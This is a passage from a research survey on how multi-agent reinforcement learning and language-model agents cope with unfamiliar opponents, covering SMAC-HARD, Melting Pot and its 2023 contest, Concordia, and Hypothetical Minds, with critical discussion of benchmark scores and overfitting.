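The losses vary widely between scenarios. QMIX still won 99% of battles between two teams of three marines. In the scenario with two marines against one Zealot, all five methods that Deng and colleagues tested won at least 98% of battles against the original order and none against the mixed scripts. The original Zealot turns towards whichever marine is attacking it, so the marines can take turns distracting it. In SMAC-HARD, it keeps chasing the same marine, which has to keep running without a mistake while the other shoots.

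### Scripts the agents have not met

The last row of the table shows how agents trained only against the original order performed against the mixed scripts, which they had not seen before. This resembles the test with held-out bots in rock-paper-scissors, except that those agents had trained against 33 bots and these had trained against one. In 12 of the 23 scenarios, QMIX, MAPPO and two other methods each won no battles.

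Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents had overfitted, that is, learned tactics that work against one particular opponent and fail against others. This is probably right, but SMAC-HARD also uses modified two-player maps, and Deng and colleagues do not report how the same agents do on those maps against the original order. If the modifications make the battles harder for these agents, they account for some of the drop.

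The scenarios that pit three Stalkers against Zealots support the overfitting explanation. Against unseen scripts, agents trained with QPLEX won 36% of battles with three Zealots, 51% with four and 86% with five. MAPPO's win rate also rose, from 41% to 45% to 54%. Deng and colleagues suggest that agents can beat three Zealots in training just by attacking aggressively, but have to learn proper kiting to beat five. Kiting works against many scripts because a Zealot has to catch a Stalker to hit it. The other two methods fit the pattern less well. QMIX did best against four Zealots, and HAPPO won no battles against four or five, though it had also struggled against five in ordinary training.

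### Robustness and identification

Kiting helps a team against unfamiliar scripts even when the team does not know which one it faces. A policy that does well against every script without identifying it is robust. A policy that identifies its opponent infers the script from the enemy's earlier behaviour, and may then act differently in situations that otherwise look the same. With the two marine scripts, for example, an identifying team would watch which marines the enemy shoots at first, then decide whether its wounded marines should retreat or advance.

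An average win rate can show that a team is robust, but it is evidence that the team identifies the script it faces only if it is clearly higher than the best win rate possible when treating all scripts alike. Deng and colleagues don't report that baseline. If kiting alone wins 95% of battles, identifying the script can add at most 5 percentage points.

Later work with SMAC-HARD has mostly used it to compare training methods. *MARPO* (2025) adopts it because agents tend to overfit to SMAC's limited range of opponents. Jo, Lee and Han (2026), in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that their method beat every alternative they tried against the mixed scripts. The method tracks the three best joint actions so that the team can switch quickly if its estimates change. This switching, which they describe as adaptability, happens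 during training. In the test, each agent takes the action its trained network rates highest. The network may have learned to tell the scripts apart or learned a policy that works against all of them, and the win rate is consistent with either.

Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, provide a more useful comparison. They extended SMAC-HARD with enemy teams that they trained by reinforcement learning and then froze, so most of their opponents have fixed policies but are not scripted. The agents face one team throughout each battle, either one they trained against (the "seen" tests) or a new one (the "unseen" tests). In two of the three StarCraft scenarios, the training opponents came from QMIX and a related method, VDN, while all the unseen ones came from a third, QTRAN.

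SLICR agents have an explicit opponent model. Each agent condenses its own observations and actions into 32 numbers. During training, it must use these numbers to reconstruct what the enemies see and do and to predict their next five actions, much as PopRL had to guess which rock-paper-scissors opponent it faced. The agent's policy takes the 32 numbers as an input.

In battles of three Stalkers against three Zealots, SLICR won about 90% against unseen teams, while LIAM, an opponent-modelling method from 2021, rarely won. But LIAM won only about 40% against the teams it had trained with, and it learned from a different reward from SLICR's, so its losses to unseen teams are weak evidence about how well either method recognises opponents.

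Rafieioskouei and colleagues also trained a version of SLICR that learns one strategy for all opponents and does not use the 32 numbers. They compared the two versions in StarCraft and in a simulated football game, where an attacker tries to score against a goalkeeper and five defenders. The StarCraft results are win percentages, and the football results are goals in 100 attempts:

| Task | With opponent model: seen | With opponent model: unseen | One strategy: seen | One strategy: unseen |
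|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines on each side | 99 | 89 | 96 | 87 |
| Two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side | 98 | 98 | 98 | 92 |
| Three Stalkers against three Zealots | 100 | 86 | 98 | 87 |
| Football, all defenders behind the attacker | 47 | 37 | 12 | 14 |
| Football, two defenders in front | 40 | 44 | 24 | 12 |

In StarCraft, the single strategy did almost as well, even against unseen teams. These scenarios can therefore show that a policy is robust, but identifying the opponent can improve the score very little.

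Some of the unseen opponents in the second scenario may not have been new to the agents. Three of the five training opponents were the game's built-in AI at difficulty level 8, and three of the five unseen ones were the same AI at level 10. Michalski and colleagues found that the difficulty level made no difference in the original SMAC, though it may matter in this version, which uses different maps.

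The football results are better evidence of identification. The version with an opponent model scored 1.7 to 4 times as many goals, against teams whose tactics ranged from defending near their own goal to pressing the attacker. However, its network was nearly twice as large, and it was also trained to reconstruct the opponents' behaviour, which may have helped it learn the game in general. A more direct test would replace the 32 numbers during a match with those from a match against a different team. If the attacker still played as well, it was probably not using the numbers to identify its opponent.

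## Melting Pot: unfamiliar players in social dilemmas

In Melting Pot, a free set of games from DeepMind, agents share a world with unfamiliar players whom they can help, exploit or punish. In a StarCraft battle, by contrast, the scripted army is always an enemy, so the agents never have to decide whether to help it. Most of the Melting Pot games have mixed motives, and many are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does badly if all of them do. Leibo and colleagues released the first version in 2021 with about 85 test situations. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) increased the number to more than 250.

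### Residents and visitors

A researcher first trains a group of agents, called the focal population, together in one of the games, with unlimited practice. The evaluator then fills some of the places in the game with focal agents and the rest with bots that were not part of their training, called the background population. Training is over by then, but an agent with a memory can still adapt during an episode (one play of the game). Hypothetical Minds, a later language-model agent, tries to infer the bots' strategy as it plays.

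In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the bots, and the test shows whether the group's cooperation survives a few outsiders. In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal agents, and the test often shows whether an agent can fit in with other players' customs. Leibo and colleagues compare the problem to that of a company selling self-driving cars, which have to drive well whether they are a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

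The score is the per-capita focal return, the average payoff of the focal agents. If m of the players are focal, and R_i is the total payoff that player i can expect over an episode, then

focal return = (1/m) × Σ R_i, summed over the m focal players

The bots' payoffs do not count.

The evaluator draws each focal player at random from the trained group and may draw the same agent more than once. A group that relies on a fixed division of labour is therefore likely to do badly. Suppose seven agents train together until two always do a necessary chore and the other five never do. If a test has four focal players, the chance that none of them does the chore is (5/7)⁴, or 26%. Leibo and colleagues also run a test without bots, in which copies of a single agent fill every place, and an agent that leaves the chore to others does badly there too.

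### Building a bot that cleans when others clean

In the game Clean Up, seven players collect apples, worth 1 point each, in an orchard near a river. As pollution builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Players have to leave the orchard to clean the river, so everyone would rather collect apples while someone else cleans. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps.

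One of the bots for this game cleans only when others are cleaning. That rule takes one line to write, but a program that can find its way around, spot pollution and pick apples takes far more work. Leibo and colleagues therefore had a neural network learn the movements and wrote only the rule by hand. They call this the puppet method:

1. Choose events in the game to serve as goals, such as cleaning up pollution or eating an apple.
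2. Train a network that receives a goal along with its view of the game. Switch the goal at random intervals, and reward the network for pursuing whichever goal is current.
3. Write a short Python script that sets the goal during the test. For this bot, the goal is to clean if enough other players are cleaning, and otherwise to eat.

The network contains several policies and mixes them in proportions that depend on the goal. If policy z gives action a the probability π_z(a | x) after observations x, the bot chooses that action with probability

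π(a | x) = Σ α_z(g) × π_z(a | x), summed over the policies z

where the weights α_z(g) for goal g add up to 1. The network learns the weights along with the policies, so the designers don't have to decide which policy serves which goal. The script relies on events that the game reports, so it doesn't have to recognise cleaning from an image.

Many of the other bots need no script, because a single reward is enough to produce the behaviour. For example, the designers make a bot that always plays rock in a version of rock-paper-scissors by rewarding it for collecting rock. All the bots have fixed policies during the test, but only the part of a puppet that sets its goals follows a hand-written rule, as tit-for-tat does.

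The bots have to work with unfamiliar agents, so the designers train them with varied partners, including some that pursue the game's ordinary reward as a tested agent would. They then run each candidate with other bots for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it doesn't behave as trained. This check is fairly light, and a learned bot could still behave oddly with a player unlike any it trained with, whereas tit-for-tat follows its rule against any opponent.

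In the 2021 version, the basic reciprocating bot cleans as long as at least one other player does. If a focal agent starts cleaning, the bot joins in. The river then has two cleaners, which is usually the most efficient number. If the agent then leaves to eat, the bot stops cleaning.

A "suspicious" version of the bot needs to see two others cleaning. Once two focal agents have started and the bot has joined them, there are three cleaners, one more than necessary. An agent that has learned to go back to the orchard whenever more than two players are cleaning will now leave. The bot then sees only one other cleaner and leaves as well, and the one remaining player can't keep up with the pollution. Both agents should stay, even though three cleaners would be wasteful in any other company. (Agapiou and colleagues raised the two thresholds to two and three other players.)

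Other Clean Up tests call for quite different behaviour:

| Bots | Players | What the bots do | What works for the focal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 3 agents, 4 bots | Clean most of the time and rarely eat | Eat |
| Free riders | 4 agents, 3 bots | Eat and never clean | Clean together, so that apples grow faster than the bots can eat them |
| Turn-takers | 3 agents, 4 bots | Switch between cleaning and eating every 200 steps | Clean while the bots eat |
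| Reciprocator | 6 agents, 1 bot | Cleans only while enough others do | Keep enough agents cleaning |

No single routine is best in all four tests. For example, turn-takers that begin by eating look just like free riders for the first 200 steps, so an agent that responds like grim trigger will stop cooperating with them too early. A high average over these tests would therefore be some evidence of adaptation. But the papers compare agents only with a random player and agents trained on the test itself, so we can't tell how well the best single routine would do.

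### Good partners who did badly with strangers

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three reinforcement learning algorithms in each of 21 games, for a billion steps per agent. In games that weren't purely competitive, they also trained a "prosocial" version of each, whose reward was the group's average payoff instead of its own.

Prosocial training worked well among agents that had trained together but often failed with strangers. In Stag Hunt, for example, a player who chooses stag earns 4 if the other player does too and 0 otherwise, while a player who chooses hare always earns 2. With two of the algorithms, prosocial agents did about as well as selfish ones in training, but their test scores were closer to random play. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so bots that defected could exploit them. An agent that keeps choosing stag with a partner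 that always chooses hare earns 0 instead of 2.

Selfish training wasn't a general solution either. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. Selfish agents failed even when they trained directly on the test scenarios, a method Leibo and colleagues had intended to give a rough upper limit on the score.

In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues found that trained agents scored close to random in several groups of games, including team cooking and a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players collect items before confronting each other. In one cooking test, a player that moved at random did better than every trained agent because it stayed out of the skilled bots' way, while the trained agents obstructed them. But the low cooking scores are weak evidence about how agents deal with unfamiliar players, because Agapiou and colleagues left out the extra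 training rewards that researchers usually add to this game, and it is very hard to learn to cook at all without them.

A high score can also mislead. The papers put results on a scale that usually runs from 0 for random play to 1 for an agent trained on the test. In Coins, which has the same payoffs as Coin Dilemma, the random player's raw score was so far below zero that every trained agent looks good by comparison, even though none had learned to cooperate.

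### The 2023 contest

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe a public competition that used Clean Up and three other games:

- In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena, eight players collect items that stand for cooperation or defection, then confront one another.
- In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant berries, which ripen faster if everyone plants the same colour, but players differ in which colour they prefer.
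- In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn points from the walls they claim. They can break into other rooms and eliminate other players for the rest of the episode.

Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios and read the bots' code. The organisers held back another 51. For ten days, they gave teams their scores on 12 of these and let them revise their agents, so the final wasn't completely unseen. No team had access to the held-out bots or their code. In the final, 23 teams each entered up to three sets of agents, which played 80 episodes of all 51 scenarios. The organisers ranked teams by average focal return, on a scale where 1 matched the best baseline from earlier work. Eight teams scored above 1.

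The winning team, Marlshmallows, used no learning. It wrote a separate policy by hand for each game, and in two games the policy began by identifying which players were teammates and which were bots. Its agents relied on prearranged signals, as the Southampton programs did in the 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament. This was possible because most Melting Pot tests include several focal players.

In Territory: Rooms, every Marlshmallows agent opens with the same routine of turning and firing the beam it uses to claim walls. A neighbour that doesn't do this must be a bot. Later in the episode, when two players first see each other, each has to fire the beam to identify itself. A bot might fire at the right moment by chance, so the agents also count how often each player fires. There are only eight other players to greet, so anyone seen firing more than eight times is a bot. The agents attack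 any bot they can reach and take advantage of the delay before it can fire again.

In Clean Up, the agents line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the rest only eat. One cleaner leaves to eat if it has recently seen at least two other players in the water, and the other does so if it has seen three. So the whole team eats if the bots are doing enough cleaning. Another of the top six teams, monkey_king, also had its agents form a line, count their teammates and assign roles accordingly.

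MeltingTeam, also in the top six, believed that the ideal policy in the prisoner's dilemma game was to cooperate with teammates and defect against bots. The team found it too difficult to distinguish teammates from bots using images, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone.

The winning agents adapted to what they saw in a limited way, by sorting players into teammates and everyone else, which doesn't require estimating a bot's strategy. Their team, Marlshmallows, won despite having the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma game among the eight teams that Trivedi and colleagues profiled. In that game, its agents preferred to collect defection items and then confronted the nearest player. This earns a lot from bots that always cooperate, but the public scenarios also included bots that respond to one, two or three defections by defecting for the rest of the episode.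 The agents would also often have defected against each other.

### What happened to the bots

Trivedi and colleagues also looked at how much the bots earned. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and the problem was especially severe with hand-written policies. In one Territory episode, two focal agents killed the only bot near them and then shared the territory peacefully.

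The scoring rewarded eliminating the bot because it left out the bot's loss. Suppose two focal players and a bot share territory worth 30 points, or 10 each. If the focal players eliminate the bot and destroy a fifth of the territory in the process, 24 points remain, and they get 12 each. The focal return rises by 20%, although the total falls by 20%.

In a competitive game, the bots' payoffs are the agents' payoffs with the sign reversed, so there is no need to measure them separately. But two agents in a mixed-motive game can earn similar amounts and have very different effects on everyone else. In Melting Pot's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each, while a lone defector earns 4 and its partner earns 0. An agent that defects against an unconditional cooperator therefore earns 1 point more than it would by cooperating, and the bot earns 3 less.

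As a test of adaptation, the focal return correctly reflects that agent's success in finding the best response. But the organisers were looking for agents that achieve their goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". The Cooperative AI Foundation told entrants on its *Cooperative AI Contest* page that a high per-capita return would require cooperative behaviour, but the winning entry showed that cooperation was often unnecessary.

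Leibo and colleagues had already proposed the bots' average payoff, or background return, as a secondary measure because it might indicate how agents would affect people in the real world. In their 2021 tests, bots generally earned more alongside prosocial agents than selfish ones. The contest didn't use the background return in its ranking.

The background return is also hard to interpret by itself. A high return can reflect generosity rather than skill, as when an agent cooperates with a constant defector, giving the bot 4 points and earning nothing. A low return doesn't always indicate harm, either. The altruistic bots in Clean Up rarely eat apples, whichever agent is visiting, and the group does best if the visitors eat them. An evaluator therefore has to compare what the same bots earn alongside different agents, and consider the focal return as well.

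The contest's organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between teammates and bots, but they hadn't allowed for hand-written policies, which overfitted to the focal return more than learned ones did. After the contest, they concluded that ranking teams on each game separately would have prevented a team from winning by excelling in only a few, and that the held-out scenarios should have differed more from the public ones. They also thought that scoring entries on several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial play.

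### Concordia: the same test with language models

The 2024 successor contest used language-model agents and took place entirely in text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on the 25 teams that submitted final agents. Every agent used Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the code around the model, such as its prompts and memory. In Concordia, the simulation software, a "game master" reads what each player tries to do and decides what happens.

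The five settings included merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike and two villages negotiating a defence against raiders. As in Melting Pot, the agents were residents in some scenarios and visitors in others. The organisers kept 14 scenarios for the final evaluation.

Smith and colleagues define the cooperation score as the proportion of players who adopt jointly cooperative strategies, which would address the main problem with the focal return. But they also write that the contest derived its cooperation scores from individual returns, in settings designed so that agents had to cooperate to do well. If so, the contest relied mainly on the design of its settings to avoid this problem, and Melting Pot's organisers had made a similar assumption.

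The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest possible result in each scenario to the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several entrants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios, which suggests their agents had overfitted to those scenarios. Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024 and sometimes failed to produce a meaningful response, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

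Two entries again tried to recognise certain other agents. Secret AIgent looked for copies of itself to cooperate with, and Sherlock looked for possible colluders and changed its strategy if it found any. They came 20th and 23rd of the 26 agents, including the baseline.

The organisers ranked agents mainly by Elo, a rating system from chess that depends on who does better than whom. They then had the top five agents and the baseline play one another:

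| Agent | Elo in the held-out scenarios | Elo against the other finalists |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Super agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities based on how the other players had behaved, fell from first to last, though three other ranking methods put it fourth of the six. The overall winner was Cgcal, which tried to find common ground between the players while also considering its own profit.

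The first-round ratings of these five agents were so close that their order meant little. MegaMind led Cgcal by 24 points, which corresponds to doing better in about 53% of comparisons. Against the other finalists, Cgcal led by 128 points, which corresponds to about 68%. Fixed background players could separate the best agents from the worst, but they were a poor guide to which of the best would do well with one another.

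## Hypothetical Minds: inferring a bot's strategy within an episode

Hypothetical Minds, an agent that runs on the language model GPT-4, tries to work out the rule a particular bot follows and exploit it before the episode ends. The winning agents in the Melting Pot contest only sorted other players into teammates and everyone else. In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested the GPT-4 agent in 30 Melting Pot scenarios without telling it which bots it faced. It had not practiced the games and began every episode with only its instructions.

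The scenarios come from four games. Two are versions of rock-paper-scissors played on a map, one for two players and one for eight. Players collect items that stand for rock, paper or scissors, then fire a beam at another player to start a duel. Each player starts with one item of each kind, and the payoff depends on the proportions the two players hold. A clear win usually earns 3 to 5 points. The third game, a two-player prisoner's dilemma, works the same way, with items for cooperating and defecting. In the fourth, two cooks on opposite sides of a kitchen make soup together.

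### From a guess in words to a move

The agent never sees what its opponent has collected, so it has to infer this from its own reward. Suppose it enters a duel with five rock items, one paper and one scissors, and earns 3.57 points. The opponent must have held mostly scissors. (Six scissors, one rock and one paper would give exactly that reward.) After each duel, the agent goes through these steps:

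1. Ask GPT-4 what the opponent probably played.
2. Compare the answer with what each current hypothesis predicted, and raise or lower that hypothesis's value.
3. If no hypothesis has a high enough value, ask GPT-4 for a new one, such as "this player always plays scissors". GPT-4 sees the record of duels and up to five of the best earlier hypotheses, which it can refine.
4. Ask GPT-4 to predict the opponent's next choice under each hypothesis still in use.
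5. Choose a reply to the prediction of the validated hypothesis, or of the newest one if none is validated.

GPT-4 then turns the choice into a few destinations, and ordinary pathfinding code moves the agent. In the eight-player game, the agent keeps separate hypotheses about each of the other seven players and decides which of them to confront.

### When a hypothesis counts as validated

Each hypothesis starts with a value V of 0. After each prediction, the agent updates it:

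V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and the learning rate α is 0.3. Four correct predictions in a row raise V to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. The fourth validates the hypothesis because it takes V above the threshold of 0.7. The agent then stops looking for new hypotheses and bases its plans on this one. If the next prediction is wrong, V falls to 0.76 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.76) = 0.23.

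A single wrong prediction always ends a hypothesis's validation, since even a perfect value of 1 would fall to 0.4. It usually takes three more correct predictions to validate the hypothesis again. Dropping a hypothesis this quickly is useful against a bot that changes strategy during the episode, but less useful against one that occasionally moves at random. After a random move, the agent goes back to planning on its newest hypothesis, which may be worse than the one it just dropped. GPT-4 is instructed to repeat a hypothesis that already explains the record well, which reduces this risk.

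A hypothesis can pass the threshold by luck. Random guesses among rock, paper and scissors have a 1 in 81 chance of being right four times in a row, and random guesses between cooperation and defection have a 1 in 16 chance. A wrong hypothesis can also make correct predictions. For example, while the agent cooperates, it can validate "always cooperates" against a bot playing grim trigger, and then decide to defect.

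### Results in rock-paper-scissors

Cross and colleagues compared Hypothetical Minds with three other GPT-4 agents that used the same movement code. ReAct reasons before it acts, Reflexion also reviews how its last plan went, and PlanReAct makes a high-level plan first. PlanReAct is the closest comparison because it lacks only the steps for generating and testing hypotheses. They also compared it with two reinforcement learners. PPO trained for 100 million steps, and OPRE learns a set of broad responses to other players' behaviour. The OPRE scores came from Agapiou and colleagues' earlier tests.

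These are average points per episode in the two-player game:

| Bot | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | PlanReAct | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 50.5 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 0.2 |
| Always paper | 59.6 | 13.2 | 13.0 | 0.1 |
| Always scissors | 63.8 | 31.0 | 14.4 | −0.3 |
| Plays whatever beats the agent's last choice | 23.2 | −3.5 | 21.1 | −0.1 |

An agent that makes the same choice every time averages 0 over the three constant bots, as in the earlier worked example. Hypothetical Minds averaged 58, which is strong evidence that it adapted. PlanReAct averaged 14, and both reinforcement learners stayed close to 0.

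The results are less clear against the bot in the last row, which follows the same rule as Copybot. An agent that happened to cycle from rock to scissors to paper would win every duel after the first without knowing the rule. Hypothetical Minds beat PlanReAct by only 2 points here, well within chance variation.

Cross and colleagues' agent had the highest average in all nine two-player scenarios. They write that it did reliably better than the alternatives in every one, but in three its lead over the runner-up was smaller than the standard error of the difference (the typical size of chance variation). One of the three involves a "gullible" bot, which is supposed to scout what the agent is collecting and counter it. They found that the bot often scouts badly and repeats the same choice, so beating it doesn't require a feint.

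In the eight-player game, Hypothetical Minds had the best average in six of eight scenarios. It averaged about 26 points when all seven bots made the same choice. In other populations, some bots beat a player who adapts to the majority. In one, two thirds of the bots always play rock, while the rest switch to scissors after two duels and beat anyone who has settled on paper. The agent scored 16.2 against that population and 11.6 against the version where most bots play paper. Where most play scissors, it scored −2.6, compared with Reflexion's 10.6, largely because of one very bad episode. Cross and colleagues ran only five episodes per scenario, so each episode makes up a fifth of the average.

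Similarly, in the kitchen game, Hypothetical Minds had a much larger advantage when it had a partner worth adapting to. With a skilled partner, it earned 628 points, compared with 403 for the best alternative. With a partner that never moved, the scores were 427 and 398.

### Reward before and after validation

For two-player rock-paper-scissors, Cross and colleagues also aligned the episodes at the duel where a hypothesis passed the threshold and averaged the rewards before and after it. The agent's reward was near zero or negative while it gathered information. The reward began to rise after the agent first formed a good hypothesis, jumped just before validation and stayed high afterwards.

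This timing is better evidence of inference than a total score, just as a rising win rate was for the people who played Brockbank and Vul's bots. In a game played on a map, the timing also helps rule out faster item collection as the explanation, because that would raise the reward from the first duel onward.

Part of the rise in reward comes from how the agent defines validation. A hypothesis passes the threshold only after several correct predictions, and if the agent was acting on those predictions, it won those duels. The reward just before validation would therefore be high even if the hypothesis had been correct by chance. But such a hypothesis would soon start to fail, and the agent's average reward would fall back towards zero. The average stayed high after validation, so the validated hypotheses usually predicted the bot's next move.

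To find out which parts of the loop mattered, Cross and colleagues removed some of them and repeated the two-player game. Asking GPT-4 for a hypothesis and a plan in separate steps worked better than asking for everything at once. Scoring the hypotheses improved results further, and letting GPT-4 refine the best ones helped most against the bot that beats the agent's last choice. Keeping any old hypotheses at all produced the largest gain, but keeping more than three made little difference. Without this help, GPT-4 found the right rule inconsistently and had no record of which guesses had worked.

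Another version dropped the instructions to reason about the other player and asked only for a good strategy. It did well against adaptive bots but struggled against constant ones. Against the bot that always plays rock, it produced a long list of general advice about staying flexible and unpredictable. This version also scored its strategies by actual or imagined reward instead of by correct predictions, so the comparison doesn't show which change hurt its performance.

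### Why OPRE earned more in the prisoner's dilemma

OPRE earned almost nothing in rock-paper-scissors, but it had the highest overall score in the prisoner's dilemma. Over all ten scenarios, it averaged 48.8 points, compared with 40.8 for Hypothetical Minds and 39.2 for ReAct. The results for individual bots are more informative:

| Bot | Hypothetical Minds | Best other GPT-4 agent | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
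| Always cooperate | 78.7 | 87.2 | 102.5 |
| Always defect | 21.9 | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| Grim trigger | 31.6 | 29.2 | 36.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 37.4 |
| Tit-for-tat with occasional random defections | 46.7 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| Cooperates for a while, then defects | 20.9 | 28.4 | 38.3 |
| Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat | 42.1 | 36.8 | 38.7 |

Cross and colleagues suggest two explanations for OPRE's lead. A fixed rule such as tit-for-tat or constant defection can score well in this game without inferring the opponent's strategy, and OPRE probably collects items more efficiently. Their own agent often crossed the map to fetch an item even when there was one near its starting point.

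The scores against the constant defector give a rough idea of how much movement matters. The best reply to that bot is to defect. All four GPT-4 agents, which share their movement code, scored between 21.9 and 24.0, while OPRE scored 34.5. Most of that gap probably comes from OPRE fitting more duels into an episode.

OPRE's other scores look like those of an agent that defects against nearly everyone. The payoffs here are Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0, scaled by the items the players hold. If both players add five items of their chosen kind to the two they start with, a defector earns 4.16 per duel against a cooperator and 1.41 against another defector, a ratio of 2.96. OPRE's scores against the constant cooperator and the constant defector had nearly the same ratio, 2.97. Against tit-for-tat and grim trigger, it earned only 5% to 8% more than against the constant defector. An agent that always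 defects would gain about that much from those bots' one opening cooperation if an episode has around 25 duels. Confirming that OPRE mostly defected would take a record of its choices, but an agent could earn these scores without inferring the bots' strategies.

Comparing only the GPT-4 agents removes most of the difference in movement. Against tit-for-tat, Hypothetical Minds earned 10 points more than the next best GPT-4 agent. It cooperated more consistently and sometimes forgave a defection, while the others often fell into alternating defections. It also did best of the four against the bots that defect until punished. Cross and colleagues report that it defected until the bot began to cooperate, then cooperated too. This is a sensible response, but an agent playing tit-for-tat with some forgiveness would do much the same without knowing which bot it faced. Cross and colleagues did not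 test that fixed rule on the same movement code, which would be a useful baseline.

Hypothetical Minds also made some mistakes that lowered its score. The safest way to play against grim trigger is to cooperate every time, which should earn about as much as mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat. The agent earned only 60% as much, so it must have set off permanent retaliation in many episodes. It earned even less, 27.8 points, against a bot that tolerates one defection and retaliates after the second. It did worse than the other three GPT-4 agents against the bot that cooperates and then switches to defection, perhaps because it kept trying to restore cooperation.

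*Beyond Successful Play*, the hide-and-seek study, avoids the movement problem by using a game with only two actions. Melting Pot mixes skills together, and *Beyond the high score* (2025) addresses this by labelling each of the contest's 51 scenarios with the demands it makes, from a list of 16. Researchers can then estimate separate abilities as well as a total.

### What the researchers built by hand

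Cross and colleagues converted the game's images to text for GPT-4 by matching small squares of each image against examples they had labelled by hand. They also explained the payoffs, advised the agent on how many items to collect and told it that opponents almost always collect one kind.

Some of the instructions hint at the kind of opponent in a bot test. They say that the other player may use "the same pure policy every time" and is not necessarily a smart agent that adapts. They also name Melting Pot, and GPT-4 may have been trained on its published documentation, which describes the bots. The agent still had to work out which bot it faced, but its score measures GPT-4 together with these instructions and could be lower in a game without similar hints. Cross and colleagues list the need for human preparation as a limitation.

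GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B in every game where the researchers compared them. An episode of about 1,000 steps with GPT-4 took 45 minutes and cost around $10, which helps explain why the researchers ran only five episodes per scenario.

### Later work

In their 2025 study of plain rock-paper-scissors, Cross and colleagues used the same loop and update rule without a map, so movement could not affect the results. With GPT-4o, Hypothetical Minds won 74% to 77% of rounds against most of the bots with simple patterns, while ReAct won 14% to 50%. Hypothetical Minds failed against the bot that copies the player's last move, often because it inferred that the bot was trying to beat that move.

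Neither testing more hypotheses at once nor making its guesses more random helped the agent find the rules it had missed. When it was given a hint that the bot's shifts might depend on the last result, its win rates against the two bots of that kind rose to 67% and 72%. The loop can pick out a good hypothesis only if the model proposes it.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 30 scenarios with a newer model, so the results describe what a 2023 model could do. Other researchers have used different parts of Melting Pot. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), an agent that predicts its partner's intention played a cooperative mining game with three of the official bots, none of which it had trained with, and outperformed the comparison methods. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval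 and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents in six Melting Pot games, including the prisoner's dilemma, alongside players with pre-trained policies. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) replaces hypotheses in words with short programs that reproduce the other agent's behaviour.

Hypothetical Minds has also served as a baseline in other cooking games. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) paired Hypothetical Minds with 12 unfamiliar partners that preferred different kitchen tasks. In eight of nine settings, it scored below both reinforcement learning agents designed for new partners.

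The same study shows that an agent can identify what its partner is doing and still respond badly. In an open kitchen, a language-model agent called ProAgent correctly identified its partner's current task 78% of the time. In 41% of the decisions where it was right, its own task did not fit, often because it was still carrying out an old plan. Goel and colleagues' agent was right 79% of the time, but it interrupted its plan when the partner did something unexpected, and its rate of ill-fitting tasks was 20%. Hypothetical Minds may have a similar delay, because it reconsiders its hypotheses only after a duel or a delivered dish.

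Writing out a hypothesis before acting doesn't always help newer models. In their hide-and-seek game, Xie and colleagues asked models to state the opponent's strategy, its next action and the best reply before choosing. Against one of the reasoning bots, this raised GPT-5.4's payoff as hider by 9 points per 50-round match, but its gain as seeker was too small to distinguish from chance. Against a bot that plays win-stay, lose-shift, the same format lowered the payoff of Qwen2.5-32B, an older open-weight model, by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider. An ambiguous instruction may have contributed to the hider result.

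## Language models facing fixed strategies: recognition and response

An agent can recognise its opponent and still reply badly, as ProAgent did in the kitchen game, or reply well without recognising its opponent. Total points and cooperation rates don't separate these cases, so some recent studies of language models measure recognition and play separately. Most of this work uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the right reply depends on which bot the model is facing.

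### Five bots and a constant defector

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, in 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five bots. Before each move, the model was given Axelrod's payoffs and the last ten rounds, and was told that the game had a 70% chance of continuing. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose a move.

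To follow the model's view of its opponent, Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions: which of the five types is the opponent, and which move is best? They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. The questions branched off from the game, so they didn't affect the model's play. These are the results before any reasoning and after all of it:

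| Bot | Identified, before | Identified, after | Best move, before | Best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
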